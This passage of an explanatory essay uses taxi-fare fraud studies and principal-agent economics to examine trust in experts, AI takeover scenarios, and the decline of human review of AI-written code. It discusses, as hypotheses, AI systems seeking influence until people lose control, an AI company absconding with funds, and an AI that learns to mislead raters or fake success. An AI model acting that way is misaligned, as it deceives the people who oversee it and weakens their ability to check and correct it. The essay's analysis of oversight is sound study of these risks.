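| Foreigner | The same as the visitor, but in English | About twice as long on average | About 20% |

The foreigner seemed not to know the fare rules either, which are the same throughout Greece. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) estimated that this apparent ignorance raised the chance of a manipulated bill by about 15 percentage points. The 2011 version of the study, which covered 174 rides, had suggested that drivers cheated richer-looking passengers more, but the published version found no apparent effect of income.

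Drivers had a financial reason to take longer routes. By the 2011 calculation, a minute of detour at 40 km/h earned a driver about 37 cents after fuel, compared with 16 cents for a minute in a traffic jam. Drivers who leased their taxis paid a fixed sum per shift and kept the rest of their fares. Even so, detours averaged only 1 km in a ride of 12.9 km in the 2011 data, and most drivers in the published study served passengers honestly and charged the correct price.

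Like someone being driven to the airport by a friend, the Athens passengers could predict that they would arrive without predicting the turns, and they did arrive. But passengers who didn't know the city couldn't be sure in the same way about the length of the ride. The drivers knew the city equally well whoever the passenger was, and some used that knowledge against the passengers who were least likely to notice. This problem doesn't arise with a friend, who also cares about the passenger's time and money. A taxi driver wants to reach the airport and to earn a good fare, so the passenger can fully rely on him only for the part of the result that both of them want or that the passenger can check.

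Overcharging also depends on who pays the fare. Quartz's *Don't ask for a receipt* reported a later Athens experiment with 400 rides, in which every passenger claimed not to know the city. Half of them also said that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers were 17% more likely to overcharge that half, and did so by adding false charges instead of taking longer routes.

Better monitoring doesn't always remove the temptation to take advantage of customers. In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi found that taxis drove about 7% further than necessary on airport routes, and further still with passengers from out of town. Uber tracks each trip and collects ratings, yet its drivers were more likely to make detours on airport routes when prices had surged.

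A passenger can protect herself by following the route on her phone, as Balafoutas recommends. The phone gives her an independent check, so she doesn't need to know the city or how to drive. A driver's history would help too. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) found that some New York drivers almost always make detours and the rest almost never do. But someone who hails a taxi usually knows nothing about the driver's earlier trips.

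### What the trust depends on

Prices, guarantees and phones are only some of the things that help keep experts reliable. A surgeon's patient benefits from at least seven such supports, and each depends on something that could be missing.

| Support | How it protects the patient | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | The hospital knows how his earlier patients fared | New cases resembling the old ones |
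| Liability | She can sue him for negligence | A court that can establish fault, and something for him to lose |
| Reputation | Bad results cost him referrals | People hearing about them |
| Rival experts | Another surgeon can review his decision | Similar skill and independent judgment |
| Limited authority | He may operate on her but can't touch her savings | Somebody knowing what he could do within the limits |
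| The option to leave | She can go to another hospital | Another hospital, and time to reach it |
| Shared motives | He would be horrified to harm her | His being much like other people |

The supports for relying on an expert back one another up. If a surgeon's bad results never reach a court, his colleagues may still notice them. The patient doesn't need to predict the surgeon's choices, but somebody usually has to recognise a bad one afterwards.

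The Athens drivers' behavior suggests that shared motives matter a great deal. A driver who took a visitor the long way round earned more and was unlikely to be found out, yet most drivers didn't do it. Fear of complaints may explain some of this honesty, but decency, pride in the job or habit probably explains much of the rest.

### Would cleverer agents cost more?

Economists study delegation as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and may have other aims. Because the principal can't see everything the agent does, the agent can earn more than the work requires. Economists call this excess the agency rent and use it to measure part of the cost of delegation.

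Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project. Working hard costs him the equivalent of €10,000 and raises the project's chance of success from 50% to 90%. The owner can't see how hard he works, so she pays only a bonus for success. The bonus must be at least €25,000 to make hard work worthwhile for him, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of €25,000 is €10,000. With that bonus she pays €22,500 on average, and the €12,500 above the cost of his effort is his agency rent. Competition from other managers won't necessarily remove the rent, since any replacement would face the same temptation to slack. A comment under *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) explains that if she could watch him, she would write a penalty for slacking into the contract.

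Robin Hanson used this research to criticize one of Paul Christiano's AI scenarios, in which AI systems that tend to seek influence spread through society until people lose control. For example, an automated company might take its money and run. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson answered that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures. He has argued that a cleverer agent need not cost the principal more.

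The manager example shows how he could be right. If a more able manager can do the same work at a cost of €4,000, a bonus of €10,000 is enough, and his rent falls from €12,500 to €5,000. But suppose he is instead better at making a failed project look like a success, so that it appears to succeed 80% of the time even when he slacks. Hard work then raises his chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points, so if the work still costs him €10,000, the bonus has to be €100,000. Once he can fake success 90% of the time, no bonus will make him work. Whether extra ability makes him cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on whether he uses it to do the work or to fake success.

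Carlier and Davidson concluded that AI alignment resembles the principal-agent problem, but that findings about that problem don't transfer easily to AI. The models rarely include agents who are more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results. In the example, raising one probability from 50% to 80% changes the manager's bonus. Agency rents also cover only part of what people fear from AI. The worst outcome for the owner in the example is paying a bonus for nothing.

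That limit on her losses depends on courts. A manager who could empty the company's accounts and escape would find that more tempting than the bonus. *And the AI would have got away with it too*, a reply to Hanson, points out that some fraudulent investors do escape punishment, and that his argument relies on institutions or rivals to stop AI systems from abusing their power. The economics of bonuses doesn't show whether institutions could do that, and the reply expresses doubt that people can count on it.

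Contracts also leave gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares these gaps to the difficulty of specifying an AI's goal. A consent form for an operation doesn't forbid the surgeon to sell photographs of the patient, but the surgeon knows not to. An AI trained on human writing may know this too, but people would still need evidence that it acts on that knowledge when nobody has written the rule down.

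### Where AI differs from a surgeon

A surgeon is far more skilled at surgery than his patient, but not than the rest of his profession. Another surgeon can read his notes, recognise a poor decision and explain it to a court. Vinge's Principle applies to the patient but not to the people who supervise the surgeon on her behalf. If an AI were better at surgery than every human surgeon, the licensing board, the insurer and the judge would all be in the patient's position. They could still count how many patients recovered, but they might not be able to tell whether the AI had recommended an unnecessary operation.

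Other AI systems could serve as the rival expert, and a defender of Hanson's view would expect them to. But these systems may not be independent enough. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may resemble the second doctor in the table, who trained with the first and shares some of his mistakes. Two copies of one model are closer to the guru and his follower. Coady's doubts about Goldman's principle don't apply to copies, because a copy hasn't chosen the original on its merits.

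Copies also change how mistakes are spread. Suppose 10,000 surgeons each see a patient with the same rare condition, and each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging it. About 100 patients get the wrong treatment, and comparing them with the other 9,900 can reveal the mistake. Now suppose all 10,000 hospitals use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that it misjudges the condition in every case. On average, 100 patients still get the wrong treatment, but now there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 do, with no correct decisions for comparison. But engineers who find the fault can fix it everywhere at once.

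The support from shared motives is the hardest to assess. An AI doesn't need rent money, so it may lack the taxi driver's reason to cheat. But if its training rewarded answers that people rated highly, it could have learned to seek high ratings, which would give it a reason to mislead people who can't check its answers. We can't assume that it would have the scruples of the honest Athens drivers.

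Operators have some powers over an AI that a patient lacks over her surgeon. They can test it on thousands of past cases before giving it a real one, record everything it does and replace it within a day. But one version's record may not predict how the next version will perform. Liability and reputation give the company that sells the AI a reason to be careful, but they don't enable it to foresee what its product will do.

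### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programming is one of the first fields where people have delegated much of the work to AI but still check it themselves. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the program. This review is an example of the rival-expert support in an ordinary workplace, where the reviewers can often understand the work.

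He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when it labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

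| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total more than tripled, so the number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment.

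Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those that AI wrote drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. They were also no less likely to get a human review. Checking seems to have declined mostly because of the volume of work, so the decline would be a problem even where reviewers and AI are equally skilled.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a feature. But these measures cover only visible results, like a taxi driver's record of passengers delivered, so they miss many faults and can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it may not be typical.

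Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI code from 224 organisations. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. They typically looked at a smaller share of those with detectable AI use, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

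In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI had made code review more burdensome. They described more and larger pull requests, some of them poor, whose authors didn't always take responsibility for them. Tired reviewers then skimmed the code or skipped checking it. Some companies instead treat human review as the bottleneck. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

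Reviewers may also try less hard when they expect the AI to be right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the person needs a reason to put effort into learning which option is best. When that effort is valuable, the principal is more likely to let the person decide, and to invest less in making the AI reliable. A programmer who approves code after an AI has reviewed it has a similar motivation problem, since she may assume that the AI has already caught anything serious. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these automated reviewers, so it is still unclear how much they catch.
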